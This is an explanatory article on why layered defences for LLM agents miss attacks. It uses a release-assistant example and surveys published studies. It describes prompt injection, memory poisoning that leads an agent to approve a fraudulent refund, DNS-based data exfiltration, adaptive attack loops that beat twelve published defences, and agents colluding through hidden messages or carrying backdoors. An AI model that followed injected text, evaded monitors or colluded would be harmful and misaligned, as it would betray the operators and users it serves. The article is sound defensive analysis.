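# Attacks that layered defences for LLM agents leave uncovered: attacks built for one architecture, compromised dependencies and insiders

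## What is a layered defence for an LLM agent, and which attackers is it built to stop?

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as reading mail, running code or calling an online service, and carries them out through tools. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the term has no settled definition, and uses a similar one, in which the system pursues a user's goals using external tools. Coding agents, browsing agents and chat assistants that can execute code are all examples.

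A layered defence, or stack, puts several kinds of defence around one agent, so that an attack must defeat or avoid each of them. Teams combine defences because each one lets some attacks through on its own.

Most layered defences start from the threat of prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the system. In an indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system. A misled agent can do more harm than a misled chatbot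 because it can forward the contents of an inbox or change a file, while the chatbot can only give a bad answer.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Writers usually compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless program runs them. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's text goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this solution does not carry over to LLMs. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C similarly points out that an LLM predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far,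 with no separate category for instructions.

Developers wrap each passage in role tags that mark it as coming from the operator, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give these sources different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how closely the model's internal representation of roles follows these tags. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they put an entire short conversation inside user tags. The probes still gave passages in the style of the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, the same as under the correct tags. That case study used one open-weight model, though style also outweighed tags in the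 other models they checked. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least role confusion and 70% where they measured the most.

A model may refuse an injected command because it recognises the command as part of a web page, in which case it should also ignore unfamiliar commands. It may also refuse because its training included similar attacks, in which case a new wording can get through. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely mostly on familiarity with known attacks. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), an earlier study, measured how well nine models separated instructions from data and found no dedicated mechanism for doing so in any of them. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning produced a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful.

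Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the problem as a theorem. Imagine an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted source, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate this observer can reach is

P = ½ × (1 − TV)

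where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie. If the two sets of representations are identical, TV is 0 and the observer is tossing a coin. If they never overlap, TV is 1 and the error disappears. Any overlap leaves some error. For single words the overlap is certain, since a word has the same starting representation whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in context, the three researchers assume the overlap and do not prove it. The result is also silent on size: a TV of 0.998 would leave an error of only 0.1%. So it rules out a guarantee, and a low failure rate remains possible.

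Pant and colleagues exclude from the theorem any system in which a mechanism outside the model controls which tool calls run. Such a mechanism can enforce a rule even when the model has followed the wrong instruction, which is why most of a layered defence sits outside the model.

Tools also make the confusion more damaging. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, connect this confusion to the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which somebody induces a program with legitimate authority to misuse it. David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises teams to put more effort into limiting what the system can do than into keeping bad text away from it.

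### The layers around a release assistant

One example of an LLM agent is a release assistant for an open-source software library. It reads public bug reports, edits the library's code, runs the tests and can publish new versions of the package to a registry, from which other developers install them. It relies on a model from an outside vendor and on the third-party packages that the tests need. It connects to the bug tracker through a tool server, a program that offers tools to an agent, commonly over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It also loads a skill (a reusable bundle of instructions and often code) that describes how the project makes a release. Anyone on the internet can file a bug report, and a bad release reaches everyone who updates.

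The team that runs the assistant protects it with six layers of defence. The model's developer supplies one of them, trained resistance to attacks, before the team deploys anything. The other five act while the assistant works.

| Layer | What it takes in | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trained resistance | All the text the model receives, bug reports included | Which action the model proposes |
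| Input classifier | Each bug report or comment, before it reaches the model | Whether the text goes through |
| Tool permissions | Each tool call the model proposes, with its arguments | Whether this agent may make that call |
| Sandbox with restricted outbound traffic | File access, processes and network connections of the code the agent runs | Which of these succeed |
| Output or action checks | The finished patch, comment or package | Whether it moves to the next step |
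| Human approval | A request to publish, with the changes attached | Whether the release goes out |

Trained resistance is usually an instruction hierarchy. The model learns to rank the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) above the user's messages, and both above anything a tool returns. The experiments with role tags show that the model tends to follow this ranking but doesn't always.

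The input classifier is a guard classifier, a separate model that accepts or blocks what enters or leaves the agent. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, built one that turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how far the passage is from stored examples of harmless text and how close it is to stored examples of attacks. Passages that score above a threshold are checked again. Used alone, this filter wrongly flagged 8.2% of harmless passages. Most false alarms in their tests came from legitimate text that resembles instructions, such as documentation of system commands. Bug reports contain a lot of such text, so the release team will feel pressure to set a threshold that flags fewer passages.

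Ordinary code can enforce tool permissions, so no wording in a bug report can change them. The permissions still have to be narrow. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* that some skills declare which types of tool they may use but not which targets, so a skill with permission to read files can read any file on the machine. The release assistant may read bug reports, edit files in one repository and start the tests. It can request a release, but a separate service holds the publishing credential.

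GitHub, the code-hosting company, has built a product with a similar design, called Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists its four principles: defence in depth, no secrets for agents, vetting of every write, and logging of everything. According to InfoQ (2026), the workflows have read-only access by default, and any change must go through an output that people can review, such as a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

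The sandbox confines whatever the agent runs, which for the release assistant includes the test suite and every package the tests load. A firewall allows outgoing connections only to listed addresses. Such rules cover the channels that the people who wrote them thought of. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google and several universities and companies, describes a flaw in the coding agent Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running a common network diagnostic whose address lookups could carry secrets to an attacker.

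Output checks run after the agent finishes its work and before that work takes effect. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a job that runs after the agent and searches its output and code changes for signs of injection, leaked secrets and malicious patches. Because the job relies on AI analysis, it can miss threats, as an input classifier can. An output check can also be plain code, such as a rule that no release may change the list of maintainers.

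The last layer is human approval. Maloyan and Namiot propose four permission tiers for coding agents. The agent can read files inside the project silently, and its writes to project files are logged. Shell commands, network requests and access to other projects need confirmation, and the agent can never touch credentials or system settings. The release team also requires a maintainer to confirm every publication. How much this helps depends on how carefully the maintainer looks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through prompts may create an illusion of oversight.

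### What published threat models leave out

A threat model describes an attacker's abilities, knowledge and goals. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in a test, means little without one. Three published threat models for prompt injection show how much these assumptions differ.

Ramakrishnan and Balaji put three layers of defence around retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) put four defences around six cooperating agents that analyse financial documents. Maloyan and Namiot reviewed the literature on coding assistants and ranked attackers in three levels.

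| Threat model | The attacker can | The attacker cannot | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and Balaji | Influence the documents the system retrieves | Change the model, the system prompts or the core application logic | 847 fixed test cases on seven models |
| Paul and Nandy | Control content that at least one agent processes | Control the agents themselves | 14 attack routes with 50 fixed test attacks each |
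| Maloyan and Namiot | Post content; publish tool servers, skills or extensions; at the top level, intercept network traffic | Change the system prompt, intercept the main channel between user and agent, or reach the user's machine except through the agent | 78 earlier studies, with no replication |

Ramakrishnan and Balaji report that their full stack cut the attack success rate from 73.2% to 8.7%, on models that are now several generations old. Paul and Nandy report a fall from 31.2% to 4.2%. Both results are encouraging, but they apply to attackers who write content.

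Suppose somebody plants malicious code in a package that the release assistant's tests load. Ramakrishnan and Balaji assume this cannot happen if the package is part of the application, and none of their 847 cases would reveal it, because every case is a piece of retrieved text. One of Paul and Nandy's 14 routes is a poisoned tool description, so they test part of the danger from a bad tool. They don't test the code behind the tool, and they list supply-chain compromise among the threats that need separate treatment. Maloyan and Namiot include malicious publishers among their attackers, but their figures come from other people's experiments, so they don't measure how often a complete stack of defences stops one.

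All three threat models leave out insiders. A maintainer of the release assistant may be able to rewrite the system prompt, add an address to the firewall's list or approve a release, and the threat models assume an attacker can do none of these things. Paul and Nandy fix each agent's tool access in what they call immutable configuration, which the agent cannot change. But an administrator wrote that configuration and can presumably replace it.

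*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states the underlying assumption more openly. It treats the model as untrusted and allows that it may contain a backdoor, a case that Ramakrishnan and Balaji exclude. All of its security arguments depend on the trusted computing base working correctly. This base consists of the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the monitor that enforces the policy. The attacks it analyses come from outside and need no prior compromise of that base. People appear as a weak link mainly through mistakes, such as a policy that permits too much.

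Every experiment has to limit its scope, and all of these studies state their limits. The error is made by teams that apply the studies' numbers to a system whose attackers have other powers.

Fixed test sets also fail to test a defence against adaptive attacks, even from attackers who only write content. The author of an adaptive attack knows the defence or gets feedback from it, and revises the attack until it succeeds. Ramakrishnan and Balaji's 847 cases are 200 templates and 647 variations on them. Their attacker does not know how the target is implemented, and they acknowledge that the evaluation assumes static attack patterns. Paul and Nandy did revise test attacks that failed, but against the baseline, which was the agents' system-prompt guardrails. They describe no such revision against the finished stack, and they warn that adaptive attackers may do better. Their 4.2% is therefore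 best read as the success rate of attacks tuned to a weaker system. Attacks written before a stack existed are very unlikely to exploit how its parts fit together.

More test cases do not necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports on research in which a larger set of successful attacks could be one attack repeated many times, and training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Wording alone can also decide a result. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), one form of a request to leak a secret failed every time against GPT-4o, while the strongest rewordings, which presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement, succeeded every time. The paper cautions that its pooled rates depend on the wordings chosen, as do the results of fixed-wording benchmarks generally.

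### Three classes of attack, and the risk that remains

These exclusions correspond to three classes of attack.

An architecture-specific attack is an adaptive attack that exploits how one system's parts are connected, not just the weakness of any single part. Suppose the release assistant's classifier screens comments one at a time, while the model receives the whole discussion. An attacker who learns this can look for comments that are harmless individually but harmful together. The attack could work even if the classifier and the model both perform as well as they did in testing, because the classifier never receives the comments together.

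A supply-chain compromise is an attack delivered through a package, tool, skill, model, dataset or service that the agent's operator has chosen to use. It succeeds where the stack contains a trusted component, which is a part the defence relies on to behave correctly but does not check. Candidates in the release assistant include the test packages, the tool server and the skill with the release instructions.

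An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access to the agent, its configuration, its model or its infrastructure. The maintainer who approves releases is the last layer of the defence, and no other layer checks that maintainer's motives.

The classes overlap. If a thief takes over the account of a maintainer of one of the test packages, the release team faces a supply-chain compromise. The people who run that package face something closer to an insider, because the malicious version arrives with a real maintainer's authority. If the stolen account belongs to the release team itself, the thief is not strictly an insider, because they have no legitimate access, but the defences that help are largely those used against insiders, such as a second person's approval. An insider can also pass the stack's configuration to an outsider, who can then use it to build an architecture-specific attack.

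Prompt injection can also fall into more than one of these classes, because a component can carry hostile text as easily as hostile code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) reports on Ox Security's study of 542,207 open-source components. Of the agent skills Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none of them ran code on installation or import. Ox sells security products, and the percentages cover only what it flagged, so they don't measure how common bad skills are. The findings do show that a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss some bad skills.

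Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen defences are in place. A measured success rate covers only the kinds of attack that the test included. Repeated attempts also increase the risk. If each attempt had an independent 4.2% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, and bug reports are free to file. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be well below or above that. Attacks outside the threat model have no measured rate, which is easy to mistake for a low rate. David C advises risk owners to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product removes. He adds that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

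## Why can several defences together still miss an attack?

An attack can get past a set of defences in two ways. It can bypass some of the layers because it changes nothing that they examine, or it can pass through every layer when they all fail to stop it. A better classifier may reduce joint failure, but it can't stop an attack whose text or code never reaches it.

### Attacks that never pass through a layer

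Malicious code in one of the release assistant's test packages is an attack of this kind. It runs when the agent starts the tests. The input classifier receives only the usual bug reports, so halving its error rate would not stop the attack.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, mapped gaps of this kind in published research. Chu sorted 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 by the part of the agent system they concern and by the time between an attack's arrival and its harm. The seven parts are:

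- the foundation model
- the agent's planning and reasoning
- its memory
- its tools
- coordination between agents
- the ecosystem of packages, tool servers and model files
- governance, which covers logs and accountability

These parts, which Chu calls layers, are places where an attack can happen. A real system may have several defences at one of them and none at another.

The first two of the four time scales are a single call to the model and a single session. The third covers attacks that span several sessions through stored memory. The slowest covers backdoors in a model's weights that stay inactive until triggered, and behaviour that drifts as an agent accumulates biased experience, neither of which is tied to sessions.

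Many monitors examine one session at a time, so they can miss an attack spread across several. Chu gives an invented example in which a help-desk agent reads a receipt attached to a refund request. The receipt contains an instruction in tiny text to remember that one user's refunds above $500 need no check. The agent answers the ticket normally and stores the instruction in its long-term memory. Six weeks later, in another session, it retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Each session's log shows routine work. A rule in ordinary code that sends every refund above $500 to a person for review would still have stopped the payment, because it depends only on the amount.

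Seven parts and four time scales make 28 combinations. For seven of them, Chu found no defence in the surveyed literature.

| Part of the system | Time scale | Surveyed papers on this combination |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Within one session | 9 |
| Foundation model | Across sessions | 4 |
| Foundation model | Dormant or gradual | 6 |
| Tool execution | Dormant or gradual | 3 |
| Coordination between agents | Dormant or gradual | 1 |
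| Ecosystem | Across sessions | 1 |
| Ecosystem | Dormant or gradual | 0 |

Chu writes that three of the seven combinations contain documented attacks, namely those for tools, coordination and the ecosystem across sessions. That number is too low, because the survey also describes published backdoor attacks on foundation models, which belong in the third row of the table. The survey counts papers in six combinations, though some of those papers may not be about attacks.

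The count of seven is also uncertain. Chu sorted the papers alone, with no second person to check, and does not claim that any cell count is accurate to better than one paper either way. A single paper is enough to fill an empty cell. The survey's robustness tests cover a different result, the small share of research (6.3%) on slow attacks against coordination, the ecosystem and governance. The set of defence papers is also small, with its size given as 18 in one place and 15 in another, and it leaves out most of the defences that companies have deployed without publishing.

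A filled cell is also weak evidence, because it means only that someone claims a defence covers the combination. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that cross sessions or lie dormant, so nobody can use them to check those claims.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses a different classification but finds similar areas of weak coverage. It reviews 274 papers, of which 92 propose or evaluate a defence technique. Most of the defensive work concerns injection. The least covered attacks include those that occur before the agent starts to run and instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another. Of 25 papers that benchmark attacks, 14 test what tools return, 9 test what users type, one tests persistent memory, and none tests messages between agents.

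Prompt-injection research has the same gap. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 papers and notes that most works treat retrieval databases and training data as trusted, although some attacks arrive through them.

The number of papers on an attack shows how much researchers have studied it, but a good defence may still stop an attack that few papers cover. Software teams restricted what third-party code could do long before they had agents, and surveys of agent security may not count those controls. The surveys are more useful for identifying attacks where a team should look for evidence before assuming that one of its layers applies.

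### Can a control detect an attack on another part of the system?

Chu also offers a theorem, which holds that a control on one part of the system has no power to detect an attack confined to another. Let X be everything the control examines, and suppose that it raises an alert according to some fixed rule applied to X alone. Now suppose that the attack changes something else and leaves X exactly as it would have been. The rule receives the same inputs, so it produces the same alerts:

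P(alert | attack) = P(alert | no attack)

The control still goes off now and then, but only as often as it gives false alarms.

The proof is correct, and it takes only one step because the definitions contain nearly all of the conclusion. The theorem covers only controls that examine a single part of the system and attacks that change only a single part. How far it applies to a real stack depends on how many controls and attacks fit that description.

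Chu considers the condition on controls mild because most deployed defences examine only one kind of data. A filter for tool results, for example, does not receive the messages between agents. Many defences meet the condition, but some guard classifiers receive the user's request, the tool's output and the agent's proposed action together, and Chu excludes these from the theorem.

The condition on attacks is much harder to meet. An instruction injected into a tool's output enters the text the model reads, changes the model's plan and then produces a tool call. By the time it does harm, it has altered several things a control could examine. Chu describes the most dangerous attacks as chains that cross several parts of the system, and the theorem does not cover those either.

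Most harm requires an action, such as a payment or a network connection, and a control on that action can stop the harm wherever the attack began. In one of Chu's comparisons, signing packages, which is a control on the ecosystem, may keep a malicious file out of a coding agent's project. If the file gets in anyway, a sandbox around the agent's tools limits the damage.

Chu then infers that every part of the system without a control is exploitable in the worst case. This requires the further assumption that some attack can do its harm there without disturbing anything a control examines elsewhere.

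The theorem still provides a useful question to ask about each layer: would this attack change any of the layer's inputs? For the malicious test package, the release team could answer as follows.

| Layer | Does the attack change its input? |
|---|---|
| Trained resistance | Probably not, if the tests report a normal result |
| Input classifier | No |
| Tool permissions | No, since the agent makes its usual call to start the tests |
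| Sandbox with restricted outbound traffic | Yes, if the code opens files or connections |
| Output or action checks | Only if the code alters the patch or the finished package |
| Human approval | Only if the alteration appears in what the maintainer reads |

The assistant has six layers of defence, but perhaps only one of them works against this attack. The team therefore learns little from counting layers until it specifies the attack.

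### What remains after the recommended defences

For seven classes of attack, Chu lists controls that a team should use together and the risks that would remain. The table below summarises the list.

| Attack | Recommended controls | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Separation of instructions from data, output filter, sandbox, confirmation of irreversible actions | Machine-optimised text that reads naturally; instructions that persist in memory |
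| Memory poisoning across sessions | Access control, agreement between several sources, records of origin, trust scores for retrieval | Several sources that agree on a malicious entry; gradual drift |
| Compromised tool server | Verified inventory of components, signed manifests, a sandbox for each server, call logs | A vendor with a valid signature that attackers have compromised; descriptions that change later |
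| Jailbreaks that spread between agents | Signed messages, models from different families, monitoring for correlated behaviour, sandboxed channels | Hidden messages; compromise through shared memory |
| Dormant backdoor in a model | Model files of verified origin, audits of fine-tuning, inspection of weights, long-term monitoring | Triggers that testing never touches; changes too subtle for inspection |
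| Agents that collude through hidden messages | Audits, structured outputs, different models | New ways of encoding the messages |
| An agent whose own behaviour departs from its purpose | Action logs, a baseline of normal behaviour, drift detection, human review | Dormant backdoors; detectors that need many sessions before they work |

Some attacks that one defence misses are left to another in the list. For example, the memory controls have to handle an injected instruction that persists in memory. Other attacks have no further defence in the list. If attackers take over a vendor whose signature the team accepts, the signature check passes, and the remaining protection is the sandbox and the call log.

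Chu reports no test of any of these combinations. The combinations also repeatedly rely on audits of memory across sessions, trust labels on what tools return, and adequate action logs, none of which the surveyed literature yet provides. The table is best treated as one researcher's informed judgement about what each set of controls would miss.

The table has no row for human insiders. The last class, which Chu calls the "agentic insider threat", covers models that behave badly because of their training or experience. Elsewhere, though, the survey lists developers and operators among the people whose betrayal a design should withstand.

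### When the layers fail together

Even if an attack passes through every layer, the chance that all of them miss it depends on how their failures are related. Write M₁ for the event that one layer misses an attack, and M₂ and M₃ for the same event at two later layers. Then

P(M₁ and M₂ and M₃) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

where the vertical bar means "given that". This formula always holds. It reduces to the simple product P(M₁) × P(M₂) × P(M₃) if each layer is just as good at catching the attacks that escaped the earlier layers as it is at catching attacks in general. The failures are then independent. Anyone who multiplies miss rates from separate tests is assuming this, often without saying so.

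Suppose two layers each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.25% of attacks, or one in 400, get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 5% get past both, and the second layer adds nothing. If they never miss the same attack, none get past both. Testing each layer separately would give the same 5% miss rates in all three cases.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several defences for one shared reason. Suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses come from such a cause, perhaps because the same vendor trained both on the same examples and some new wording defeats them both. The shared cause then accounts for 1% of attacks, and each layer misses another 4% for reasons of its own. The joint miss rate is approximately

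0.01 + (0.04 × 0.04) = 0.0116, or 1.16%

That is more than four times the figure for independent layers. A third layer with the same weakness would lower it only to about 1.01%, whereas three independent layers would give 0.0125%. Further layers of the same kind cannot lower it below 1% because of the shared cause. The 20% share is an assumption for this example, and the share in a real stack could be much larger or smaller.

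Layers can also fail together without sharing any component, because some attacks are harder for every layer to stop. If 90% of attacks are easy and each of two layers misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses 41% of those, each layer's overall miss rate is again 5%. Even if the layers fail independently on any given attack, both miss 1.69% of all attacks, nearly seven times the 0.25% found by multiplying their overall miss rates, and almost all of the attacks that get through are hard ones.

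Shared causes of failure are common in defences built around language models. Just over half of the 92 defence papers that Shahriar and colleagues analysed use a second model as a monitor. Shahriar and colleagues warn that an external monitor shares vulnerabilities with the agent when both belong to the same model family. In the release assistant, the agent, the input classifier and an AI-based output check could all be versions of one vendor's model. The maintainer who approves releases is a different kind of check, but a misled agent can also mislead a maintainer who reads only the agent's summary of a release.

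Several defences can share a weakness that their tests miss. Wang and colleagues counted 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks, 14 of which use automated optimisation to search for effective text. Researchers still evaluate defences mainly against attacks written by hand or from templates. Layers that all pass these tests could still all fail against the same machine-optimised attack.

Mixing kinds of control should help. A firewall fails when someone writes a bad rule or forgets a channel, but clever wording in a bug report has no effect on it. For multi-agent systems, Chu recommends using models from different families. Those models may still have similar training data, so a team would need to measure how much mixing families helps.

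Shahriar and colleagues show that published attack success rates can measure quite different events. For one benchmark of web agents, the reported rate was as high as 85.7% when researchers counted attacks that began to divert the agent, and 16.7% when they counted attacks that achieved the attacker's goal. Two other studies both reported an average of 84.30% but measured different events. Because of these differences, multiplying rates from different papers gives a number with no clear meaning.

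Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, also treat a system's risk as more than a list of component risks, because one component's failure can amplify another's. The group, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, released 10,796 recorded runs of an NVIDIA research assistant, some with defences and some without. Comparing the two sets of runs measures the combined effect of the defences. To estimate the conditional terms in the formula, a team also needs to know which layers would block each attack. One way to find out is to run the attacks in an environment where they can do no harm, with each layer set to record the attacks it would have blocked but let them continue.

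### Two experiments with combined defences

Ramakrishnan and Balaji added their three defences one at a time. The first was a filter that compares retrieved passages with known attacks. The second was a restructured prompt that marked the retrieved documents as reference material and told the model that they might contain attacks. The third was a check on the model's response, done partly by a smaller model trained to recognise signs of a successful attack.

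| Configuration | Attack success rate | Share of the previous row's successes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No defences | 73.2% | – |
| Filter | 41.0% | 56% |
| Filter and restructured prompt | 23.4% | 57% |
| All three | 8.7% | 37% |

The last column gives the formula's conditional terms, in the order the pair added the defences. Each addition clearly helped. But the experiment cannot show whether the failures were independent, because no configuration used the restructured prompt or the response check on its own.

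The later layers seem to have faced a harder mix of attacks than the filter did. The filter cut the success of the most basic attacks by 78% and of the most advanced by 42%. If the two levels had started out equally common and equally successful, advanced attacks would have made up nearly three-quarters of what the filter let through. Most of the attacks that beat the full stack were advanced.

The paper also reports that the restructured prompt reduced two categories of attack by 62% to 67%. In its results table, adding the prompt after the filter reduced those categories by 50% and 43%. If the higher figures describe the prompt on its own, the filter had already removed many of the attacks the prompt would have stopped. The paper does not say how the higher figures were measured.

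The absolute rates are unlikely to apply to current models, because the models tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, are old. With all three defences in place, the system also wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless passages and kept 94.3% of its original performance on ordinary tasks.

Paul and Nandy tested each defence separately as well as all of them together, so their results allow a rough check on independence. They ran their six agents on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, also old models by now, and reported the highest success rate among the three. The four defences were:

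- signatures on messages between agents, with a record of where each message came from
- a sanitiser at every agent's boundary, which checks format and length and uses a classifier to look for instructions
- tool access limited to each agent's role and enforced outside the model
- a detector for unusual patterns of communication

If the defences fail independently, the share of attacks that survives all four should equal the product of the shares that survive each one alone. For attacks in tool outputs, the success rate was 43% without the added defences. It stayed at 43% with signatures, and fell to 9.5% with the sanitiser, 34% with limited tool access and 38% with the detector. The prediction is

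43% × (43/43) × (9.5/43) × (34/43) × (38/43) = 6.6%

The same calculation for each category gives the following.

| Attack category | Without the added defences | Best single defence | Predicted for all four | Observed with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection by the user | 19% | 8.4% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 9.5% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
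| Cascading attacks | 28% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% |

For the first three categories, the full stack did better than it would have if the defences failed independently. The defences may have complemented each other. An instruction in an odd format might get past the sanitiser but then cause unusual traffic that the detector flags. Paul and Nandy did not test this explanation.

Cascading attacks, by contrast, got past the combined defences more often than predicted. These attacks manipulate the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, so that one compromised agent affects the whole process. The detector alone reduced their success rate to 4.5%. Based on their separate results, the other three defences should have stopped 71% of the attacks that the detector missed, but they stopped only 24%. They seem to have mostly stopped attacks that the detector already caught. Multiplying the separate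 results therefore underestimates the risk most in the category where a single successful attack does the most damage.

The evidence is thin, however. The category has three attack routes with 50 test attacks each, so the observed rate of 3.4% is about five successes in 150 attempts, and the predicted rate is about two. Different results in a few attacks would remove the gap.

Paul and Nandy's overall figure of 4.2%, weighted across their 14 routes, also does not match their table. With that weighting, the table's four observed rates average 3.2%. Attacks on tool outputs would need at least half of the total weight to bring the average to 4.2%, but they account for only 4 of the 14 routes. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the results by category are safer to use than the total.

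Paul and Nandy say message signing succeeded because injected text cannot forge a signature. But an agent that follows an injected instruction can still sign its own messages, which Chu lists as the main limitation of authentication between agents. How well signing works may depend on how well the receiving agent uses the record of a message's origin.

### How repeated attempts change the risk

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

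1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts. Reaching the same chance takes 69 attempts at 1% and 693 at 0.1%, so the number of attempts needed rises roughly in proportion as the success rate falls.

Misjudging how often layers fail together also distorts the estimate of how many attempts an attacker needs. If the two layers with 5% miss rates failed independently, an attacker would need 277 attempts to have an even chance of getting past both. With the 20% shared cause, the attacker needs only 60. A team that uses 277 in its risk assessment therefore overestimates its protection by more than a factor of four.

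An attacker's overall chance of success can change greatly when the outcomes of attempts are related. Suppose that one in ten styles of attack works 40% of the time against a stack of defences and the other nine never work, so the average success rate is 4%. An attacker who picks one style at random and sticks to it has only about a 10% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts they make. One who picks a style at random for each attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, which matches the formula. An attacker who learns from each failure, as the makers of adaptive attacks do, can do better still.

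A detector has some value even when it does not block an attack, because its alarms can lead the team to cut off further attempts. If the release team suspends an account after five suspicious bug reports, an attacker with a 4% chance per attempt has about an 18% chance of getting in before the suspension. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can open new accounts for free, or can practise on a private copy of the same agent, where no alarm reaches the team.

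An attacker can also repeat one attack against many organisations that use the same products. When they all run the same stack with the same settings, the attack may fail against all of them, but if it succeeds against one, it will probably succeed against many of the others.

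## How are attacks designed around a particular set of defences?

Most of the success rates reported so far come from attacks written by people who had not seen the finished defence. Adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, can succeed much more often.

### The loop behind an adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps:

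1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score each candidate by trying it on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the method of writing new candidates, using what the scores showed.

The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran this loop in four ways. Gradient-based attacks need access to a model's internals, which they use to calculate which changes of wording would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for better scores. Search keeps a pool of past attempts and uses an LLM to improve on a selection of them. In human red-teaming, people carry out all four steps themselves. The group considers gradient methods still unreliable for text and generally recommends the other three.

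The loop depends on the quality of the scores. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed can't tell a near miss from a hopeless idea, so the search is little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore gave their search attack the target's full output after each attempt, and another LLM's rating from 1 to 10. When the defence was a classifier, the attack also received the classifier's confidence score.

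An attacker can usually learn less about a deployed system, but can still learn something by filing bug reports and watching what the release assistant does in public.

| The attacker sees | The attacker can infer |
|---|---|
| An instant notice that the system rejected the report | The input classifier blocked it |
| A normal reply that ignores the hidden instruction | The text reached the model, which did not follow it |
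| A harmful patch that the system proposes and then withdraws | The model followed the instruction, and a later layer stopped the result |
| A connection to the attacker's own server | The attack worked, and the firewall let the traffic out |

Each observation helps the attacker choose which layer to work on next. If attackers find out which model and classifier the team uses, they can also build a copy of the assistant and watch everything it does.

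### Twelve defences, each tested on its own

Nasr and colleagues ran the loop against 12 published defences. Ten mainly address prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce content its developer has forbidden. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Main result of the adaptive attack |
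|---|---|---|
| Prompts that emphasise the intended task or forbid harm | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% success against each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter models | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | At least 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
| Hidden tests that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Success in every case against Data Sentinel, 95% against MELON |

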